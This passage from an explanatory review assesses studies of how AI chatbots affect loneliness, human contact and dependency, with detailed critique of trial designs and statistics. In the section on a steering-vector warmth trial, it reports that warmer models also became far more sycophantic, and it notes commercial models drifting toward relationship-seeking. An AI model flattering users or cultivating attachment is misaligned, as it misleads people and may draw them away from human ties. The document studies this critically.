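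| Confidence in academic ability | No detectable difference |

"Flourishing" here is a score on a questionnaire about meaning, engagement, relationships and self-acceptance. Any benefit took students only about 5 to 20 minutes a week on the app. Most of the effects were small, though, and several were only just statistically significant. If the app had no effect on a given outcome, roughly 2% to 5% of trials would still show, by chance, a difference as large as those the researchers counted as improvements. With this many outcomes, one or two of the improvements could easily be due to chance.

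The study also has commercial ties. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. Another author, De Freitas, led the companion experiments above. He advises the company and holds shares in it. The team took useful precautions. Authors with no stake in the company led recruitment and data collection, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data. Still, comparison with a waiting list cannot rule out that students reported improvement because they had received something and knew the researchers hoped it would help. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge this. An independent trial comparing Flourish with another wellbeing app would give stronger evidence.

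Cachia and colleagues suspect that loneliness fell partly because the app encouraged students to do things with other people, so the benefits, if real, may not come from Sunnie's companionship. If that is right, Flourish is a good model for a chatbot that encourages the nurse to call his sister, but weak evidence that a chatbot would help him by keeping him company instead.

Loneliness fell over the term even among students without the app, as it did in the control group of the week-long companion experiment. Osmonbekov mentions that loneliness also fell among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot in a New York pilot, but some of that decline might have happened without the chatbot.

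### Over a year

The longest of these studies, Folk and Dunn's (2026) *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Participants chose for themselves whether to use chatbots. Each time, they reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, between 26% and 30% of people in each survey reported social use.

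Folk and Dunn tested whether lonelier people later used chatbots more, and whether people who used chatbots more later became lonelier. They used a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and a broader measure of how connected they were to others.

| Measure | Did it predict chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict it four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Single question on isolation | Yes, more isolated people used chatbots more | Yes, heavier users felt more isolated |
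| Broader measure of connection | Yes, less connected people used chatbots more | No significant effect |

The two measures gave different results for the same people over the same year. With only the single question, the researchers would have reported a vicious circle in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness. The broader measure alone would have led them to report that people with weaker connections turn to chatbots, with no sign that the chatbots weaken those connections further.

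In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that feelings of isolation come and go, while people's sense of how connected they are is closer to a lasting part of their self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. This is plausible, and it would mean that a scale that measures something stable can miss a real but modest harm. But the difference could also be due to chance, because one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two effects differ in size. Researchers would have to compare the effects directly.

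The study also does not prove that chatbots caused the isolation. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as breakups and house moves, but a slower change, such as friends drifting away, could still explain both the chatbot use and the isolation. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call the analyses exploratory and urge caution. The study is most useful for showing that researchers should name their main loneliness measure before they start and report the others whatever they find.

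### Why mood can improve while wellbeing does not

The simplest explanation is that the relief wears off, as it apparently did by the next day in the week-long experiment. The nurse's hour with the app is about a sixteenth of his waking day. He reports on the WHO-5 how much of the past two weeks he felt calm, so an hour of calm each night will hardly change his answer unless some of it lasts into the next day.

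Comfort can also ease loneliness without removing its cause. If the nurse is lonely because he has nobody to spend Sunday with, a soothing conversation on Saturday night makes that evening easier but doesn't give him company the next day. A human acquaintance might invite him somewhere. In Li's trial, a third of the students who texted a peer exchanged contact details to stay in touch, while few of the chatbot users kept chatting after the trial ended.

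A pleasant conversation may also harm people in ways they notice only later, if at all. Participants in the French trial who talked to AI ate more dinners alone. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. The trial's results fit his explanation, but the researchers could not check it because they did not see the conversations.

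The timing of the questions can hide all of this. If an app asks the nurse how he feels whenever he closes it, he will always answer at his calmest. Researchers should also ask about his mood at random times of day, and have him complete the loneliness and wellbeing questionnaires at fixed intervals. If he stops using the app, they should keep asking, since the people it worked worst for may be among the first to leave.

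## Measuring ties with other people

A person can feel less lonely while losing touch with friends, so researchers need to measure ties with other people directly. Different aspects of those ties can change separately. The nurse might see his friends as often as before but enjoy it less, or have plenty of company at work but nobody to confide in.

### What to measure

| Aspect | Example of a measure | What it can miss |
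|---|---|---|
| Size of network | How many friends the person could call on for help | Whether they ever call |
| In-person contact | Time spent with other people each day | Phone calls, and whether the time was enjoyable |
| Support | Whether other people give support and encouragement | Support the person gives to others |
| Satisfaction | How pleased the person is with their friendships | Friends lost without regret |
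| Whom they turn to | Whether they would rather discuss a personal issue with a person or an AI | What they do when an issue comes up |

Researchers often measure network size with the short Lubben Social Network Scale, whose wording appears in *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*. It asks how many relatives a person sees or hears from at least once a month, how many they could call on for help, and how many they can talk to about private matters, then asks the same about friends. Each answer scores from 0 ("none") to 5 ("nine or more"), so totals run from 0 to 30. According to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, a total below 12 indicates social isolation because it means the person has, on average, fewer than two people for each kind of contact or support.

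Suppose the nurse hears from five friends every month, could ask three of them for help and can confide in two. Those answers score 4, 3 and 2 points, and his relatives add another 4, for a total of 13. He then stops ringing one friend, whom he could both ask for help and confide in. He loses a point on each of the three answers, and his total drops to 10, below the cut-off. Yet someone who loses three friends, going from eight to five, keeps the same score, because "five to eight" is a single answer.

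Researchers should ask about satisfaction with relationships separately from amount of contact, because satisfaction can fall while contact stays the same, for example if a sycophantic chatbot makes friends seem argumentative by comparison. They should also ask separately about a romantic partner, because general questions about friends and relatives can miss that relationship.

### Whom people turn to

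A person may start taking their problems to an AI well before they see less of their friends. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, for five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after the 28 days, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather talk about personal issues with a human or an AI.

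In the group that discussed personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the group that chose its own topics, the fall was 5.4% and the rise was 9.5%. Neither preference changed much among people who discussed impersonal topics, so the shift seems to come from talking about personal matters rather than from using ChatGPT every day. These are stated preferences rather than behaviour, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who says they would rather talk to an AI might still ring their sister when something goes wrong.

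Practical requests for help also keep relationships going. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office and other knowledge workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI and rate how likely they would be to seek a colleague's help. Imagining that they had used AI lowered their scores by 0.24 points on average on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. The drops for looking up facts and for getting a colleague to confirm their view were small enough to be due to chance.

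People were also more willing to ask for help, by 0.31 points, when they imagined using AI in a workspace their colleagues could see. Some explained that they wouldn't have to describe the problem from scratch. These were intentions towards fictional colleagues, so the experiment can't show how many real conversations AI replaces. It does suggest that researchers should ask whether people use AI instead of talking to colleagues. If the accountant gets her ideas from an AI assistant, her work may be just as good, but she has one fewer conversation with the colleague at the next desk.

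### Recall and daily surveys

Researchers can ask about contact either once at the end of a study or briefly every day. A single question at the end takes little effort, and *Contact Logger* reports that people's accounts of their contacts generally agree with observers' accounts. But memory is selective, and *The prevalence of dyads in social life* notes that some people, when asked about their last dinner out, may instead describe one they especially enjoyed.

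People are also poor judges of how much they have forgotten. *Contact diaries versus wearable proximity sensors in measuring contact patterns* compared conference participants' diaries with data from sensors that detected who had been near whom. Participants who thought they had recorded their contacts correctly had missed a median of four, while those who suspected they had forgotten some had missed a median of five.

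People have less to remember when they report a conversation soon after it happens. For *Routineness of Social Interactions Is Associated With Higher Affective Well-Being*, 103 older adults spent 21 days logging their conversations on a phone as soon as possible after each one. They reported more than 95% of them on the same day, after an average delay of about three hours.

Frequent surveys take more effort, however, and can change the behaviour they measure. About a quarter of the conference participants thought the study had affected how they socialised. This matters less in a randomised trial, because both groups answer the same surveys. Memory errors are a bigger problem if they differ between the groups. For example, someone who has just given up AI for a fortnight may search their memory for signs that they saw more of their friends. It is probably best to ask about contact every day,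 and about network size, support and satisfaction at the start, middle and end.

### Two rival hypotheses

According to the displacement hypothesis, people spend time with AI systems, ask them for help or confide in them when they would otherwise have turned to other people. This can happen directly, as when an accountant asks an AI assistant instead of her colleague. It can also happen indirectly, when an AI does a task that would have brought her into contact with people.

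The rival hypothesis is that AI use leads to more human contact. If the accountant finishes her letters by five, she can have dinner with a friend. A shy person might rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot and gain the confidence to have it. Talking to a chatbot might also make people want more company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which some participants chatted with an AI about personal matters. As the weeks went by, these participants reported liking time with other people more.

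Using AI can displace contact with other people or free up time for it, and both can happen in the same person. One way researchers can estimate the balance is to observe what happens when regular users stop. If AI mainly displaced human contact, these users should see more of other people, whereas if it mainly freed time, they should see less of them because their work takes longer.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

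Zhao and colleagues tested this with a deactivation experiment, in which researchers randomly assign existing users to stop using a technology for a time. Between May and July 2026, they asked 306 US ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 others to do so for one day. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

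Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The last requirement excluded people who would have wanted more money, and they may be the people who value or depend on AI most. If the nurse wouldn't give up his nightly conversations for $40 a week, the results may not apply to him.

The researchers compared how much each group had changed since the start.

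| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, compared with one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower |
| Social support | 0.10 SD higher |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.18 SD higher |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 SD higher, but chance could explain it |
| Social interactions per day, from daily surveys | 0.15 SD higher, and the gap grew |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | 0.13 SD higher on average, which chance could explain, but the gap grew |
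| Time spent working | No detectable difference |
| Emotional state and general wellbeing | No detectable difference |

These results support the view that AI displaces contact with other people. People without AI saw more of others and did not work detectably longer, so there is little sign that AI had been freeing time for their friends. In the daily surveys, the gap in social contact widened over the fortnight, perhaps because people need time to rearrange their habits. A trial lasting a day or two could have missed this effect.

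The effects are small, though. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.10 SD means about 54% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than the average person in the other group. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, so their estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, which includes effects too small to matter.

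When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement, 42% described little or no change, and 9% were negative or mixed. Only 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. Asking people for help instead of AI may therefore be only part of the explanation, although people may not notice each time they ask someone a small question they would once have typed into ChatGPT. In the mediation analysis, people's satisfaction with their interactions a week into the trial accounted for about twice as much of the fall in loneliness as the time they spent socialising.

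Participants who did without AI were less lonely, but their general wellbeing was no better. Modest social gains may take more than two weeks to affect how people feel about their lives, or the inconvenience of doing without AI may have offset those gains. The trial does not show that people are better off overall without AI, and Zhao and colleagues do not recommend giving it up.

Two weeks after the trial, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had given up AI for 14 days were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the others. They also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each, though neither difference had been detectable at the end of the 14 days. The groups still did not differ in general wellbeing.

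This group also said they were using AI less than the others. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no detectable difference between the groups. The reduction may have been real but too small to detect in that smaller sample, or it may have been in other AI products. Alternatively, people's answers about AI use, and perhaps about loneliness, may have been biased because everyone knew how long they had given up AI for. Asking the other group to give up AI for a day was meant to reduce this problem, but a day is a much smaller sacrifice.

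Two other weaknesses probably matter less. The survey at the end of the trial was completed by 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the one-day group, but Zhao and colleagues found similar effects after correcting for dropout. About a fifth of the 14-day participants who finished had used AI when they shouldn't have, which probably made the measured effects smaller than those of giving it up completely.

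The finding most relevant to long-term relationships is that loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The number of minutes they used AI each day made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so stopping changes more of their lives. If that is right, trials that introduce people to a chatbot for a few weeks will underestimate displacement. However, the researchers could not randomly assign when people opened their accounts, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

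### Character.AI users

The deactivation experiment mainly concerns people who use AI for work. Two studies of Character.AI users give more direct but weaker evidence about people who use AI for companionship.

The earlier one, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is the survey that Stanford HAI summarised. Of the 1,131 users surveyed, 237 also donated chats, which contained 464,687 messages in total. Only 12% of those surveyed named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the chat donors, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, and donors chose which chats to share. Even so, asking only about people's main reason would have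 missed much of the companionship.

People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to tell chatbots personal things. This suggests that some users are trying to make up for missing ties, but the researchers found no sign that this works. Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing on every measure they used, and it did not weaken the link between having few confidants and low wellbeing.

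Intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. So was having more confidants, but this link was weaker among heavier users. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may reduce the benefit people get from human ties. The same statistic can also be read as showing that the link between heavier use and higher wellbeing was strongest among people with few confidants, which would fit the idea that chatbots help isolated people. This reading contradicts Stanford HAI's summary of the study, in which heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few confidants.

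Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, said in a Stanford article (2026) that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". But according to the paper, a survey taken at one time can't establish cause.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still use them more intensively a year later, to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more.

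People's chatbot use at the start had no detectable direct link with their wellbeing a year later. At the second survey, however, people who were using chatbots more had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which AI use reduces human contact and the loss of contact lowers wellbeing.

People whose AI use was one SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and each additional SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 SD for this path. The part of the link between AI use and wellbeing that the path doesn't explain is 0.06 SD, more than twice as large, although that part could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless write that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link.

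The more serious problem is that later AI use, human contact and wellbeing were all measured in the same survey, and the researchers had not asked about human contact a year earlier. The study therefore does not show that displacement caused the lower wellbeing, because something else, such as a close friend moving abroad, could explain all three. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with simulated figures for AI use between the two surveys. The more heavily these figures were weighted towards people's initial use, the weaker the link with later wellbeing became.

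The measures also make the result harder to interpret. Three of the six statements in the wellbeing questionnaire concern loneliness, belonging and support from others, so people with little human contact will tend to score lower almost by definition. The question about contact covered only time spent with people in person during the past week, so an hour-long call with a sister every night would not count.

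### A trial with new users

Guingrich and Graziano avoided the problem of timing by randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants provided daily screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the trial. The researchers measured loneliness, and used 18 questions to measure social health, including belonging, support in a crisis and satisfaction with friends and family. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure, or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

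The trial is too small to be strong evidence against displacement. With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 SD either way, and Zhao and colleagues' effects were all smaller than that. Two larger trials did find signs of displacement: Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which removed AI, and the French trial, which added it and found that AI users ate more dinners alone. On present evidence, a modest loss of human contact is more likely than a gain.

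One result from the Replika trial might support the rival hypothesis. After a week, the chatbot users' desire for social connection averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 among the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks but was no longer detectable at the end of the trial. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a greater desire to connect with other people. But participants answered questions about whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", without specifying from whom. The scores could equally mean that the chatbot users felt a greater need for company. The trial also did not record whether they went on to see more people.

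Users' own judgements of how AI has affected their relationships may be unreliable. In the trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family, but they did not have better social health scores.

Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey were still chatting with Replika, while 40 of the 65 word-game players were still playing. Most of the chatbot users had therefore been chatting because the study required it, unlike people such as the nurse, who come back by choice.

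## Measuring dependency

The nurse may keep coming back because the app is worth his time, or because he finds it hard to stop even when it isn't. To find out which, researchers have to distinguish dependency from heavy use, attachment and reliance, which can all look like dependency to an observer.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Spending a lot of time with an AI or sending it many messages | The accountant has her AI assistant open all day in tax season |
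| Attachment | An emotional bond with a particular AI | The nurse would miss his character if the app closed |
| Reliance | Counting on an AI for tasks, decisions or comfort | The accountant no longer drafts difficult letters herself |
| Dependency | Continued or growing desire to use an AI without matching enjoyment or benefit, or despite harm | The nurse chats until three in the morning, bored, before an early shift |

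A person can use an AI heavily, grow attached to it and rely on it without being dependent on it. Researchers can't distinguish dependency from these by measuring hours of use.

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports a survey of 404 people who used companion chatbots at least weekly. How often people used them had no significant correlation with loneliness. Longer sessions were linked to loneliness only indirectly, through signs of problematic use. People with similar habits also fared very differently, with some gaining social confidence and others risking isolation. Because participants were surveyed only once, the study can't show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first.

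Session length also did not distinguish people who considered themselves dependent from those who didn't. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly. Milton and colleagues note that legislation on companion chatbots focuses on long sessions. Such rules would miss someone who briefly consults a chatbot about every small decision.

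### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers have written many questionnaires on dependency without agreeing on what it is. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies. Some treated dependency as a behavioural addiction, like gambling. Others defined it as handing over one's thinking to AI or forming an emotional bond with it, and eight gave no definition. Many of the researchers adapted questions about smartphones, computers or social media, and one team took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

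The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) used a version in which people rate 11 statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Several describe classic signs of addiction: thinking constantly about the chatbot, spending more and more time on it, being irritable without it, and trying and failing to cut down. Others describe harm, such as losing sleep, neglecting tasks and lying to family about how much one uses it.

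Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence separately, with five statements adapted from the Affective Dependence Scale. For example, people rate whether they always need the chatbot to be available and whether they could bear to lose it. One statement, about feeling an unbearable emptiness when the chatbot "distances itself from me", suits a human partner better than software.

Combining the answers into one score hides the most important information, which is whether the user reports any harm. Suppose the nurse fully agrees with three of the 11 statements about problematic use: he turns to the app when anxious, often opens it without meaning to, and spends more time on it than he used to. Another user fully agrees that she has tried and failed to cut down, loses sleep, and lies to her family about using the app. If both fully disagree with everything else, both average 2.1 out of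 5, although only the second has reported any harm.

Some questionnaires count the benefits of a relationship with an AI as signs of dependency. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) measures "relationship dependency" with statements such as that the AI makes the person feel less alone when they need to talk, and that it makes socialising more engaging and interesting. If an app helped someone enjoy their friends' company more, their dependency score would go up. Similarly, the emotional dependence items in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) include regarding the AI as an emotional companion.

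*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes emotional dependence in its definition of emotional wellbeing, along with loneliness, socialising and problematic use. Under that definition, a user who becomes more attached can be counted as having lower wellbeing without feeling any worse.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to this approach. They point out that researchers modelled at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction on criteria for substance use disorders, and they compare this with earlier panics in which experts treated everyday behaviour as illness. Before calling chatbot use an addiction, they want convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning in daily life. They say existing studies do not provide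 it. In a similar debate about social media, *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions screening questionnaires that use a single total score to classify people as healthy or pathological.

The objection is a good reason to distrust estimates of how many people are "addicted" to chatbots, but it doesn't show that nobody is. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) draws on discussions in 14 Reddit communities and describes people caught up in escapist role-play, relationships with AI companions or endless questions and answers. These accounts show that some users want to stop and struggle to, but not how common the problem is.

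Questionnaires can also miss people who feel dependent. Milton and colleagues surveyed 74 self-described dependent users, who mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible. They described something closer to reliance. One could not start a project without brainstorming with AI, another felt the need to consult a chatbot before making a decision, and a programmer thought their coding skills were fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. A scale built around craving and heartbreak would suit companionship users better than people who rely on chatbots for tasks and decisions.

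Researchers should report attachment, reliance, loss of control and harm as separate scores. The plainest questions are probably the most informative: whether the person has tried to cut down, whether they succeeded, and what harm their use has done. Partners' accounts and sleep records can help check the answers.

### Liking and wanting

Researchers can look for the process that may produce dependency instead of counting symptoms. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but repetition can separate them. A long-time smoker may crave cigarettes more than ever while enjoying them less than at first.

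This suggests that researchers can test for dependency without treating affection as a symptom, by comparing how much someone wants the conversations with how much they enjoy them. If the nurse looks forward to his conversations more and also enjoys them more, his growing desire may simply reflect a good experience. If he enjoys them less and less but feels a stronger pull to continue, he may be becoming dependent. Researchers need to measure both repeatedly, since a single survey can't show whether desire is rising while enjoyment falls.

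### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this idea in trials with 3,534 UK adults. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 talked to it in one session and answered another survey about a month later.

The researchers needed to vary how strongly the chatbot invited a bond while changing little else, so they used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards a particular behaviour.

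Kirk and colleagues had AI models write thousands of test cases, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, and then trained their vector on these pairs. The relationship-seeking replies contained things like humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Adding the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta, made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

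Multiplying the vector by a number sets the dose. The trials used five doses: −1 and −0.5 for cooler models, 0 for the unaltered model, and 0.5 and 1 for warmer ones. In a calibration study, 297 people perceived steadily more warmth as the dose increased, and the replies remained coherent.

Written instructions could also make a model warmer, but users can persuade it to stop following them. The researchers simulated users who asked the model to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

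However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. In tests that went slightly beyond the range used in the trials, sycophancy scores rose from 37% with the coolest model to 89% with the warmest. The trials therefore can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. Commercial chatbots may combine the two in a similar way, so the results are still useful for judging products, but they don't show that warmth alone causes attachment.

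The study randomised both the topic of conversation and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their psychological health.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

This table compares the two warmer models with the two cooler ones on 100-point scales.

| What people reported | Warmer models, averaged over the month | Change over the month |
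|---|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | 7.4 points higher | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The AI was helpful | No detectable difference | Stable |
| The AI understood them | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer models |

With each session, people found the warmer models slightly less engaging and the cooler ones slightly more engaging, which closed the gap in appeal. This is a problem for companies that train on ratings of first conversations.

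The researchers measured wanting mainly by people's sadness at the end of the week, which they call separation distress. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. That makes it an imperfect measure of wanting, since people may feel sad about an ending without wanting more every day. The researchers also paid participants by the hour, so some may have been sorry to lose the income, though that should apply equally to warm and cool models.

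Warmth also slightly increased reliance (by 2.7 points) and people's comfort in disclosing personal things (by 2.5 points). The topic had a larger effect on reliance, which was 8.6 points higher after emotional conversations than after political ones. Part of that difference probably arises because the questions covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, and a debate about tax policy, for example, offers little advice to act on.

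To measure what participants did as well as what they reported, Kirk and colleagues told them at the end that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time, for which they were not paid. About 44% of those who had talked to the AI for a month said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had talked to it in only one session. This suggests that a month of conversations created some attachment beyond ordinary politeness, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Those who said goodbye also reported more separation distress, averaging 66 points compared with 36 for those who left.

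Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. The researchers suspect these people were curious how such a formal system would respond. About 16% of them came away feeling more negative towards it, compared with 2% to 3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other models.

Appeal, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship also peaked at moderate doses. The warmest model put some people off. A study that compared only the warmest and coldest models would therefore underestimate how strongly warmth can affect people. The peak also matters because commercial models may be approaching it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, between the unaltered model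 and the moderately warm one.

Despite this attachment, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, which the researchers scored using 23 questions about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out even a small average effect over four weeks, but not larger effects on a minority or effects that take longer to appear.

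The results on conversation topics differ between versions of the paper. Emotional conversations left people with worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 SD in one version and 0.09 SD in another. One version puts the benefit of a month of political conversations over a single session at 0.09 SD, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25. This looks like a mistake, because the estimate should be in the middle of such an interval. The other version has the same interval but an estimate of 0.16 SD, which is in the middle, so the researchers most likely revised the estimate without updating the interval. If the correct interval is as wide as the printed one, it runs from about 0.00 to 0.18. Other intervals narrowed between the versions, so it may be closer to 0.04 to 0.14. Either way, the benefit is probably real but small.

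### Number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant, because averages don't show how many people came to want the AI more while liking it less.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 44.8% |
| Fell | Fell | 19.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 12.7% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.4% |

They treat falling liking with rising wanting as a sign that dependency may be forming. To show how much warmth and emotional topics contributed, they calculated the number needed to harm (NNH), a measure from medicine. The NNH is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed than would have been without it. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. If 10% of people taking a drug get headaches and 5% of those taking a placebo do, the difference is 0.05 and the NNH is 20.

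One version of the paper gives a number needed to harm (NNH) of 20 for warmer models compared with cooler ones, 28 for emotional conversations compared with political ones, and 12 for both together. The other version reports values of 23 and 11, so the revision changed little. An NNH of 23 means that the risk rises by 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points, so about 43 more people in 1,000 would show the pattern. An NNH of 11 means a rise of 9.1 points, or about 91 more people.

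The "harm" in these numbers is only a pair of trends. Someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts as harmed, even if they slept well, saw their friends and never opened the chatbot outside the study. The pattern was also common among people who had little exposure to companionship. The figures for the combined comparison imply that about 18% of people who discussed policy with a cool chatbot showed it, compared with about 26% of those who discussed their feelings with a warm one. Few people would say that the 18% were becoming dependent.

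The estimates are also imprecise. The combined NNH of 12 has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 46, calculated from its p-value of 0.004.

The values may not carry over to ordinary users either. The NNH compares warm models with deliberately cool ones, whereas the nurse would probably be choosing between a companion app and no chatbot, or between two fairly warm products. The researchers also chose the model, limited the conversations to a few minutes and paid people to have them. Ordinary users can quit when they get bored, which would protect some of them, but they can also talk all night. People who seek out a companion may be lonelier than the general public and more susceptible. Nobody knows whether these differences would make the true values higher or lower, so it would be wrong to multiply the trial's figures by the number of companion-app users.

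### Losing an AI companion

If people depend on an AI system, losing access to it should affect them. Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks and found no detectable change in general wellbeing, so serious withdrawal can't have been common. But most of these people used AI for work. They had also agreed to stop and knew they could return, whereas people who lose an AI companion usually haven't agreed to it.

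After Replika scaled back its chatbots' romantic abilities, many users were distraught, according to research cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). De Freitas and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. They propose that people identify a companion by deep traits such as its personality and memory, so a change in its intimate behaviour can make it seem like someone else, and users can feel a loss even though the app still works.

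General-purpose assistants can cause the same distress. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as cold and robotic. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues found similar grief in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. One member wrote of companions who were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". Others shared ways to preserve a companion's personality or to cope with losing it.

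Distress alone doesn't prove dependency, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. One clue is whether a substitute helps. A smoker who runs out of one brand will usually accept another, but a widow grieves for a particular person. Many #keep4o users still had a capable chatbot and wanted the old one, which looks more like grief for a particular companion than craving for chatbots in general. This isn't decisive, because they may have craved the old model's particular warmth or flattery, and some may just have found the new model worse at what they used it for.

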